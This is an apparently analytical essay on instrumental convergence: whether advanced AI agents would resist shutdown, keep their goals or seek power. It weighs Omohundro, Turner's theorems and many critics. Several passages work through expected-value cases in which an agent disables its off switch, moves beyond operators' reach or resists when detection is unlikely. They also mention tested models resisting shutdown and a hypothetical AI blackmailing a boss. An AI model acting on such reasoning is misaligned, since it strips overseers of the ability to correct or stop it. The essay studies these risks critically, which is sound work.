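In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short presentation of that paper, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that plays chess. Shutdown would be a very bad outcome by the robot's own standards because it could play no more games, so it would try hard to prevent being shut down. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources that would help it play. Unless someone designed it very carefully, it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

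In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general thesis, called instrumental convergence, that many different agents would share certain instrumental goals. His examples included survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. Stuart Russell summarized the point about survival in a line that Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

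### A reason without an instinct

The argument requires an agent that has a goal about how things turn out, is more likely to achieve it by continuing to operate, and can recognise this and act on it. People who find this far-fetched often object that machines have no survival instinct, which may well be true, but the agent doesn't need one. A coffee robot could meet these conditions without caring whether it exists. People also do many things they have no instinct for because they want something else, such as renewing a passport so that they can travel.

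Omohundro also expected advanced agents to pursue their goals consistently, because he thought self-improving systems would remove any inconsistency that might leave them worse off. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every leg and never ending up better off. According to the expected utility theorem, a result in economics, agents are open to this kind of loss unless they act as though they assign a number to every outcome and maximise the probability-weighted average of those numbers.

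In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses the same model of rational choice but doubts that such pressures would force every advanced agent to fit it. Consistency also places no limits on what an agent values, so an agent that assigned the highest number to its own shutdown would still satisfy the theorem.

### A shutdown decision in numbers

Suppose an agent values a finished task at 100 and an unfinished one at 0, and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it does nothing, its expected value is 0.7 × 100 = 70. If it can prevent the shutdown for certain by giving up *c* in value, its expected value is 100 − *c*. Preventing the shutdown is therefore better for the agent whenever *c* is less than 30.

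The losses from preventing shutdown include harm to anything else the agent cares about. If it counts lying to its operators as a loss of 50, it will not lie to stay in operation. The agent will also accept less loss to stay in operation if the task can continue without it. If a replacement has an 80% chance of finishing the job, doing nothing is worth 70 + 0.3 × 80 = 94, so preventing shutdown is worthwhile only if the agent loses less than 6 by doing so.

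An attempt to prevent shutdown may also fail. Suppose operators switch the agent off as soon as they notice the attempt. An attempt that reduces the value the agent achieves by 10 then has to succeed more than 80% of the time to be worth making. An agent with modest abilities should therefore usually leave the switch alone, though a more capable agent would have less reason to.

Designers could instead change what the agent values. One idea is to make it care about the task only while it is running. If this means that the agent gains value for every hour it works, shutdown would still deprive it of the value from the remaining hours, so it still has a reason to prevent shutdown. The idea works as intended only if the agent ignores the chance of shutdown and compares its options as though nobody will use the switch to shut it down. It then expects 100 if it leaves the switch alone and 100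 − *c* if it tampers with it, so it never has a reason to tamper.

Such an agent would be indifferent to the switch, including whether it works. If the agent could finish slightly faster by moving to a computer that its operators can't reach, it would move. It also wouldn't spend effort repairing a broken switch or leaving notes for a successor.

Another idea is to take away the whole reward if an agent resists. Resisting is then worth −*c*, compared with 70 for leaving the switch alone. But if the penalty applies only when somebody notices, an agent that cares only about the reward will consider its chances of being caught. If overseers catch 10% of attempts, resisting is worth 90 − *c*. If *c* = 0, they would have to catch at least 30% to deter the agent.

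| What the agent values | Leaves the switch alone | Prevents shutdown at a cost of 10 | When prevention pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished task | 70 | 90 | Cost below 30 |
| The finished task, ignoring the chance of shutdown | 100 | 90 | Never |
| The finished task, but nothing if it resists | 70 | −10 | Never |
| The finished task, but nothing if overseers catch it resisting (10% of attempts) | 70 | 80 | Cost below 20 |

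These arguments all assume that an agent promotes its goal by making success more likely. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines whether the existing accounts can support them.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Shutdown would frustrate the goal of the agent in this example. A general prediction about AI would require the same to be true of most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a similar result for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between the possible states of its environment. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, and a reward function assigns each state a number, its reward. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy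 collects as much reward as possible.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters. Suppose the three resting places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A corner has the highest reward in four of the six possible orders, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for two thirds of these reward functions. If the room had nine corners, the share would be nine tenths.

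They define the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward an optimal agent collects from state *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate *γ* is what a reward of 1 is worth if it comes one step later. If rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward, and a corner of the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

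The general theorems cover environments of any finite size. Suppose an agent's options after one action include a copy of its options after another, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Then, with some conditions on which states each action can lead to, most reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open. Turner and colleagues also proved that agents maximising average reward tend not to end up in any one particular state, and so tend to avoid a shutdown state that they could never leave. In Pac-Man, most reward functions would make it optimal to stay away from the ghosts, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's score.

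"Most" here refers to the versions of a reward function produced by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. For any reward function, at least as many of these versions will favour having more options as will favour having fewer. The tendency comes from the layout of the environment, so it can't be a projection of human instincts onto machines.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues caution that in many real tasks the agent can't see the whole situation, and that training rarely produces optimal policies. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that developers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking one at random. Even within the model, seeking power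 is not always optimal. In one small environment, the action leading to the more powerful state was optimal for only a third of reward functions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the result depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland", where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two corners, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in five sixths of all shuffles, so most optimal agents would go there. If this worked on real agents, developers would have an easy way to stop them avoiding shutdown. If it didn't, because a sensible agent would treat ten ways of counting sheep as one, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

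This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from the number of states. It doesn't apply to an agent that already has a goal that shutdown would frustrate, like the one that values a finished task at 100.

Thorstad also doubts that a trained agent could easily have ended up with a shuffled version of its goals. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it wasn't luck that he ended up with those values instead of the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would make most shuffles of his values criminal, but it would not make him more likely to have turned out a criminal. Similarly, what an AI comes to value depends on its training, and the theorems do not model training.

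### What random goals predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow sets training aside and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one action would destroy Sia, because Sia is as likely to prefer a world in which it is destroyed as one in which it survives.

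More complicated choices do produce biases. Gallow finds three: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. For example, suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others on later days. It will take today's prize only if it prefers it to the other nine. If its desires for the prizes are independent and random, the chance of this is one in ten.

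This resembles the result about keeping options open, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it and offers the same choice again if it survives. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so a Sia that settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play. The example shows that the option with more choices can also carry a higher risk of death. The case is odd, though, because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing further to decide, whereas an AI that avoids shutdown can usually go on to do many things.

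Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that these biases do not by themselves support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence. The calculations assume that how much Sia likes one world is unrelated to how much it likes another. Real goals tend to have more of a pattern. An agent that wants paperclips will like many worlds because they contain paperclips, and will value whatever helps bring any of those worlds about.

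The bias towards keeping one's desires matters because people may want to retrain an AI instead of shutting it down. Whether this bias exists is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent with random final goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same lotteries plus others. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would run a small risk to get it. With a little idealisation, survival usually meets this standard, because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery,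 which a surviving agent could bring about by doing nothing.

Tarsney's result about survival differs from Gallow's largely because agents in the two models can care about different things. In Tarsney's model, an agent ranks only final outcomes, so surviving and doing nothing is exactly as good as being destroyed. Sia, the agent in Gallow's model, can treat these as two different worlds and prefer either one. Which model is better depends on whether AI agents will care about how results come about, as people often do. Tarsney accepts that an agent might have an aversion to seeking power, but thinks that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should consider an attraction to power just as likely.

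He also proves that positions often can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one would prefer the first position, which guarantees a good result, because the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants just one outcome would prefer the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Without some information about the agent's goals, we can't predict which position it will choose.

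Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is partly true but may not predict much. It would predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. It may predict relatively little where seeking power is risky and even the strongest agents have rivals.

### Chess engines and conditional goals

Developers will not choose an AI's goals at random, and Boudry thinks they can choose goals that give it no reason to resist being turned off. In the March 2026 essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry argues that the word "goal" invites us to imagine AI systems as evolved creatures, whose goals persist from one situation to the next. A chess engine has a goal in a much looser sense. It picks moves that help it win, but the goal lasts for one game, or perhaps only one move, and no engine resists when someone turns it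 off just before checkmate.

The version in Human Progress recommends giving all AI systems conditional and time-bounded goals, which apply "only while you are running" and remain subject to further instructions. It also suggests a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown or reprogramming.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes an earlier version of the point about chess. A program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. A chess engine searches through legal moves, which don't include disabling the off switch.

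These arguments are correct about chess engines, but Omohundro had a different machine in mind. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a robot that values winning as many games as possible against good players, so unplugging it would prevent it from winning any more games. Omohundro (2016) also argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if an agent's goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, the agent should try to stay on. An engine whose goal covers only its next move doesn't meet this condition, but the agents people want to build may well do so.

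Many of those agents will have long tasks. A company that asks an agent to manage a building project for six months will want it to cope with crashed servers, expired passwords and colleagues who delete its files by mistake. An agent that gave up on the project at every interruption would be little use. Developers therefore have a reason to train it to anticipate interruptions and work around them, with an exception for shutdown by authorised people. That exception is hard to apply because the agent has to judge who has the authority, and whether asking for a delay or keeping a backup counts as resistance. A deadline helps only after it has passed, since the agent would still have an unfinished task for six months.

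Training is also imprecise. Programmers can specify a chess engine's objective exactly, but they train a language model by rewarding its behaviour, and it may learn something other than what they intended. Thorstad, although a critic of the wider argument, describes several cases. An agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when it was put somewhere with plenty of keys.

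Something similar could happen to a non-resistance clause. Suppose operators interrupt only one training task in a thousand. In the other 999, an agent with the goal "finish the task" would behave just like one with the goal "finish the task unless told to stop", so training might produce either. Developers could interrupt many more tasks, but the agent might still treat a real shutdown differently from the ones in training.

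Thorstad replies that language models understand human values too well to make mistakes like the one with the keys. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it could recognise what people would object to, but is weaker evidence of what an agent would do with tools and a task of its own.

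Boudry is more convincing when he says that no known case of a misgeneralised goal comes close to what the catastrophic predictions require. But his claim that today's language models are completely indifferent to shutdown is too strong as a description of their behaviour, because the models that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes resisted shutdown. Boudry would attribute this resistance to role-play.

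Omohundro did not expect rules against unwanted behaviour to hold. He thought an agent given a revulsion against changing its own code might build another agent to make the changes. A clause against resisting shutdown could fail in the same way if the agent's underlying goal still favoured staying on. If the goal lapsed at shutdown, the agent would gain nothing by getting around the clause. Boudry's proposal therefore depends on whether training can produce a goal that lapses at shutdown, rather than an ordinary goal with a prohibition added.

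### From survival to conflict

An agent with a reason to avoid shutdown has a conflict of interests with anyone who wants to switch it off, but we can't tell from that alone how it will act. Means-end reasoning favours the option with the highest expected value. In the earlier example, suppose that sending regular progress reports halves the chance of shutdown but reduces the value of the outcome by 1. The expected value is then 85 − 1 = 84. Disabling the switch reduces the value by 10 and works nine times out of ten. If it fails, the operators turn the agent off at once, so the expected value is 90 − 10 = 80. The agent will therefore send the reports. It might also bargain. If it became capable enough to disable the switch every time, doing so would be worth 90, and it would stop relying on its operators' good opinion.

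It is also much easier to show that power is useful than to show that agents will pursue it no matter what it takes. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad observes that most of us want money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. People hold back partly because they also care about fairness and the welfare of others. An AI would show similar restraint only if it had other values to weigh against its task, or if the drawbacks and risks were great enough. Thorstad therefore distinguishes the claim that agents will pursue power from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, and he finds the main arguments for the stronger claim inadequate.

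One agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He thinks that when agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power must at least partly limit the power of others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but they have not proved this and write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from other agents.

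## Whether an AI's goals work like a person's

The argument that an AI would protect itself as a means to its goals holds only if the AI has goals. Several critics doubt that AI systems have goals in the relevant sense. They think we expect them to have such goals because every intelligent creature we have met has been an animal that had to look after itself.

### The charge of projection

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of robot takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, so intelligence can't supply the goal itself. He attributed human despots to testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He found it telling that many people who predict disaster never consider that AI might develop "along female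 lines", fully able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, similarly argues that intelligence helped our ancestors dominate each other, much as horns help other animals, but that neither makes an animal want to dominate. Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had evolved from elephants, we might not connect intelligence with dominance so readily. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. The comparison is useful because male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting. Zador and LeCun also say that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but they give no evidence for this.

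All of this counts against the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. But people also seek power without that desire. Someone who hates meetings may still run for the school board to keep a school open. Pinker did consider an AI so good at reaching one goal, such as getting energy, that it overrode another, such as human safety. He replied that AI progress was "hype-defyingly slow", so engineers would have plenty of time to add safeguards. Progress since 2015 has been much faster than he expected, so this part of his argument is now much weaker.

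Critics may be right that people readily see intentions where there are none. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the usual evolutionary explanation, which is that mistaking the wind for an enemy is safer than mistaking an enemy for the wind. In the 1960s, some users of ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own statements into questions, grew attached to it and asked to talk to it in private.

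Explaining where a belief came from can show that it is poor evidence, but not that it is false. Ancestors who jumped at every rustle were sometimes in real danger. If people would fear clever machines equally whether or not the machines were dangerous, then someone who put the odds of danger at 1 to 9 should not change them on learning that people are afraid. Critics who want to lower those odds need evidence about AI itself.

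The more careful arguments that AI is dangerous don't rely on the fear. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways to achieve their goals. The researcher Eric Drexler thinks this argument also involves projection, because people invented models of rational agents as idealised models of human actors. He is right about the history, but we still have to check whether the AI agents that companies build fit the model.

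### Creatures and resources

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, contrasts how evolution selects animals with how developers select AI systems. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to maintain itself doesn't pass on its genes. Every mental ability in animals therefore evolved to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods by how well the resulting system performs its tasks, not by whether it persists.

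An AI can do without many things that an organism needs. An animal has to act to survive, whereas a stored model can sit unused for a year and work just as well afterwards. Drexler describes fleets of systems that share what each one learns, so the knowledge lasts even if individual copies don't. He thinks this kind of development by default produces "responsive agency", meaning systems that apply their intelligence when given a task or role.

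In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version contrasts the "creature frame", in which a capable AI is a being with its own aims, with a view of AI as a pool of abilities that people can organise. It also says that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct given their conditions, mainly that the system acts on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. A model can write an excellent plan for keeping a factory open against the wishes of regulators without doing anything to carry it out. Drexler would organise large projects around this difference. Some models would draft plans and others would criticise them, people would choose, and further models would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources.

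He has a good reply to Omohundro's example of a chess robot that wants to play as many games as possible. He notes that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

Drexler also argues that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become dangerously autonomous, while he only has to show that some designs won't. This works against the claim that disaster is inevitable. But a prediction of conflict requires only that some developers build persistent agents with goals that clash with ours, and safer designs won't prevent that unless people choose them.

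Readers of Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?* raised this problem with him. One wrote that AI had recently gone from chatbots to agents that pursue goals for about an hour, and expected agents with coherent long-term goals soon. The same reader mentioned a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents running on OpenAI models. Drexler's account allows for such agents. He calls their goal-seeking "contingent agency" because it comes from particular choices about training and design, and he thinks developers can correct it more easily than a drive inherent in intelligence.

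### Two senses of "goal"

Boudry argues that the word "goal" has different senses for evolved creatures and digital systems. A creature's goals, he writes, are bundles of non-negotiable drives that stay the same across contexts and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse towards self-preservation. Digital systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. He thinks nearly all predictions of AI domination assume, without argument, that AIs would have the kind of goals evolved creatures have. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent AI would just sit and wait for someone to give it input.

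The distinction is useful, but each of Boudry's definitions combines several properties that can occur separately. The agent that manages a building project for six months has a goal that covers budgets, suppliers and the weather, so the goal is neither narrow nor short-sighted. The goal needn't involve a sense of self, but it could still give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

Boudry's description doesn't fit human goals very well either. Heylighen observes that we eat without restraint when we are hungry and remember our diets when we are less hungry. Sometimes we want the best for ourselves, and sometimes we care more about other people or about saving animals. He thinks this inconsistency helps organisms adapt, and that language models have something similar. Boudry and Heylighen agree that AI has no selfish drives of its own, but Boudry thinks dependence on context separates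 AI from evolved creatures, while Heylighen thinks they share it. Heylighen's view probably fits common experience better. If he is right, people have goals that change with context and still fight, so such goals offer little protection from conflict.

### Systems that maintain themselves

Heylighen's main argument is about where values come from. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts from food and energy, and dies if it stops. The scientists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this process autopoiesis, or self-production. Because the process can easily fail, some conditions are good for an organism and others are bad for it, and Heylighen thinks all value began with this difference. Animals evolved ways to detect bad conditions before they become fatal. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry may avoid being poisoned.

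Unlike a person, an AI system makes something other than itself, such as an answer to a question. Heylighen calls it "allotelic", meaning its goals come from someone else. If the power failed, the system would stop and do nothing to restore it, because that is the job of the data centre's staff and equipment. Users and developers select AI for usefulness, so he expects it to be submissive and even to flatter people too much.

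Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports a related view from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. He says an AI would care about its survival only if it had a body whose parts depended on each other and on the outside world, with no guarantee that they would keep working. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them but overheats if it works too hard. Such a robot might ask to put off a task until the next day. A language model has nothing comparable at stake when it produces the wrong words.

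Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it. The essay uses Di Paolo's view to argue, against Hinton, that self-preservation can't be a subgoal and has to be the core goal.

This reply conflates two kinds of self-interest. Di Paolo and Heylighen give a plausible account of self-concern, in which a being values its existence for its own sake. Hinton, however, was describing instrumental self-preservation, which an agent can have without self-concern. Heylighen's definition allows for this, since he says an allotelic system can form goals that serve the goal its user gave it. Russell's coffee robot, for example, gets its goal from a person who wants coffee.

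The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects, in the same essay, that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the resources in the world or make sure that nobody can stop them. That is true of people, but Mitchell is using it to predict how machines will behave, which is the inference that critics of projection reject. We can expect the same moderation from an AI only if it has similar reasons to be moderate.

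### The frame-problem argument

Heylighen accepts that an AI built to maximise a single goal could do serious harm, for example by exploiting loopholes in the way its goal was specified. But he argues that it would almost certainly never gain enough power to wipe out humanity, because it would have too much to think about. His argument rests on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them. The argument goes roughly like this:

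1. Instrumental convergence assumes an agent with one overriding goal that determines all its decisions. A utility function gives every outcome a score according to that goal.
2. To choose the best means, the agent would have to compare all the possible sequences of actions.
3. There are far too many. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.
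4. An intelligent system therefore needs some way to pick out the relevant options before it compares them.
5. Animals do this with many partly conflicting values that evolved over time. Language models do it with values they absorb from human writing.
6. An agent that ignored everything except its one goal would lose this ability and face the impossible search again. Broad instrumental goals make the search worse. An agent trying to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for hurricanes, termites and nesting birds, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would increase the risk of rust.
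7. So an agent obsessed with one goal is astronomically unlikely to become powerful enough to exterminate humanity.

Steps 2 and 3 show that no agent can find the best of all possible plans, but a good plan is usually enough. An agent that has 30 options at each step and looks five steps ahead would have about 24 million sequences to compare. If it considers only the three most promising options at each step, it has 243. It can then take the first action in the best sequence, see what happens and plan again. This requires a rough idea of which options are promising, but not a complete utility function.

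Heylighen objects that most shortcuts of this kind work only for particular problems, and that judging whether a step is promising requires a system of values. But his argument uses "values" in more than one sense. A chess program may count a rook as worth more than a bishop, which helps it decide what to consider, but winning is still its only goal. Similarly, being able to tell at a glance which window to try doesn't make an experienced burglar more honest. An agent could have an excellent sense of what is relevant to its goal and still have no values that restrain it.

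The argument would also rule out things that people have done. Heylighen himself says that history is full of coups and poisonings, and mentions would-be Roman emperors. No would-be emperor could have listed every possible obstacle, but some became emperor. An agent that reads an email saying it will be switched off on Friday doesn't need a complete list either, because it knows about one obstacle and can start thinking about how to deal with it.

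Step 5 is more promising. Language models generate steps that are plausible in context, and people rarely suggest turning each other into paperclips. Heylighen puts the probability of a model proposing this at zero, except perhaps if it has been exposed to commentaries on Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making AI. Learning from people probably does rule out many bizarre plans, but ordinary plans can also be harmful. Heylighen gives the example of an AI that tries to save its user from dismissal by finding material to blackmail the boss. He expects developers to prevent this with guardrails, meaning training a model to reject unethical requests. If guardrails are needed, then generating plausible steps is not enough to prevent harmful plans.

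The frame problem is another reason not to apply Turner and colleagues' theorems directly to the real world, because the theorems assume an agent that acts optimally. Heylighen, like Boudry and Friederich, makes an exception for AI agents that copy themselves with variations. He thinks these agents might come to compete with people for electricity.

### Gorillas and colonised peoples

Russell's comparison with gorillas partly fits the AI case, because humans can destroy gorillas' habitat without hating gorillas or even thinking about them, and gorillas can do little about it. But Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection shaped both species. Humans would have needed food and space even if gorillas had never existed. Gorillas also had no part in making humans, so they couldn't test early humans, retrain them or decide which ones to keep.

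The comparison with humans therefore supports the claim that if an AI were far more capable than we are and had aims that conflicted with ours, our future would depend on what it chose to do. It doesn't show whether an AI would have such aims. The comparison would work better for evolved aliens, who, according to Boudry and Friederich, might well share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power.

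The Europeans who colonised the Americas were human, like the people already living there, and no more intelligent, but they had steel weapons and ocean-going ships. They also carried diseases that killed enormous numbers of people, mostly unintentionally, and Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of thousands of Indigenous allies. The colonists had come for land, silver and converts, and nobody in the Americas had built them or could change what they wanted.

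A much weaker side can't rely on threats to protect itself, and this part of the comparison carries over to AI. *AI Survival Stories* notes that states deter each other partly because they have comparable power, and that humans may be unable to deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves. Colonial history more closely matches a different danger, that one country uses AI to conquer another. The AI would then correspond to the colonists' weapons, and the selfish motives would be human.

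### The opposite mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree that it is a mistake to attribute human emotions to machines. They think it is equally mistaken to assume that AI must behave like a "mere machine", which they call mechanomorphism. One example is the idea that an AI would pursue its task until it had wiped out humanity without ever knowing that we wanted something else. An AI good at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it wouldn't care.

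This also answers a later argument of Pinker's. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that a system that pursued paperclips while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid". But a system could know about the other goals and give them no weight, just as most drivers who speed know the limit and exceed it anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 1989 he said that no machine would ever beat him, and that intelligence included intuition and imagination. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match but lost to an improved version the following year. Deep Blue searched through an enormous number of positions and scored each one with a fairly simple method, without any love of chess or learned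 intuition about positions.

So a system with a very different origin and workings can still behave as a person would. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Kasparov's intuition may have come from a general human tendency to divide the world into living things and mere objects, which was useful to our ancestors. Evolution could therefore explain both the feeling that AI is only a machine and the fear that it is a rival, but this doesn't show which is right.

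Deep Blue found a human-looking move, a pawn sacrifice, because the rules of chess make some moves good no matter who plays them. Those rules don't make it useful to gloat after a win, as people sometimes do. To predict AI from human behaviour, we need to know which behaviours are useful to any agent in the same situation and which depend on being human. Revenge and a love of high rank seem less likely to carry over to AI, because people have them for reasons that come from human evolution. Trying to stay in operation seems more likely to carry over, because it helps with most long tasks. But this incentive is less fixed than the rules of chess, since developers can partly change it by rewarding agents that accept shutdown.

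### Whether talk of drives is useful

A dispute in 2026 was about whether to describe AI systems as having drives at all. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for how governments might handle the arrival of superintelligence. Séb Krier, who works at Google, complained that it assumed a "Sand God" view of AI. He questioned whether the predicted capabilities had to come in the form of "a unitary entity with drives of its own", and recommended Drexler's work as an alternative. He said he was not objecting to the predictions about how capable AI would become.

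In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project defended describing AI behaviour in terms of motivations. It said researchers at the leading companies routinely do this because "the intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, is useful and predictive. The group added that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Boudry thinks this misunderstands the word "unitary". On his reading, Krier was asking whether any individual system has goals coherent enough for us to treat it as one agent. That seems right, since Krier likes Drexler, who stresses that a single system may consist of dozens of models that start up for brief tasks.

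The intentional stance is useful when its predictions come true, and it can predict some of a system's behavior but not the rest. We can often predict a chess engine's next move by saying that it wants to protect its queen, but we would be wrong to predict that it will stop us from closing the laptop because it wants to win. The AI Futures Project can reasonably speak of drives if this helps it predict what AI agents do. But successfully predicting how an agent books flights or fixes software would not show that the same approach can predict what it will do when someone tries to replace it.

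Something can pursue a goal for a long time without being a single creature, so Krier's point about unity doesn't settle the matter either. A large company may go on seeking profit for a century while its employees come and go. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and says she thinks companies are what people really have in mind when they imagine an AI that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. Evolved creatures do help a company keep seeking profit, because its staff and shareholders want their wages and dividends to continue. Drexler nevertheless lists profit-seeking by AI and corporate entities among the ways dangerous agency could arise.

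## When opposed interests lead to fighting

Even if an AI had lasting goals that clashed with ours, the two sides might reach a settlement without fighting. Neighbouring countries often have opposed interests but are usually at peace, and most lawsuits end in a settlement. Political theorists have long tried to explain why some clashes turn violent, and several of their explanations don't depend on how selfish the parties are.

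### Fear without aggression

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government strong enough to restrain them would fight for gain, safety and reputation. A fight over reputation could start with "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Safety is the least obvious reason to attack anyone. Someone with a good farm has to expect that others will band together and take it. Waiting for them is risky, so the most reasonable precaution is to overpower possible attackers first. Hobbes thought that because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, even those who would "be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" have to expand, since they wouldn't last long by only defending themselves.

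Hobbes expected readers to find this too gloomy, so he asked them to consider their own habits. They lock their doors at night even though they know that armed officers will punish thieves. This is good evidence that people distrust each other, but we can't infer much from it about how many are dishonest, because one burglar is enough to make a whole town buy locks.

Concern for reputation, like the love of high rank, probably carries over to AI least well. Fighting for gain requires only that an AI want something people also want, such as electricity for its work. Fighting out of fear requires even less, and neither side has to be selfish. If operators can't tell whether an agent would resist being switched off, they may switch it off as a precaution, and an agent with a task to finish may act first because it expects to be switched off.

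One side fears another only if it has some reason to suspect it. *Anarchy and War* (Pechlivanis, 2012) quotes the political scientist Randall Schweller's observation that if states wanted only to survive, we would have "a world of all cops and no robbers". It is hard to rule out aggressive goals in an AI system, because developers can't yet reliably read its goals from its inner workings.

### Human nature and particular wars

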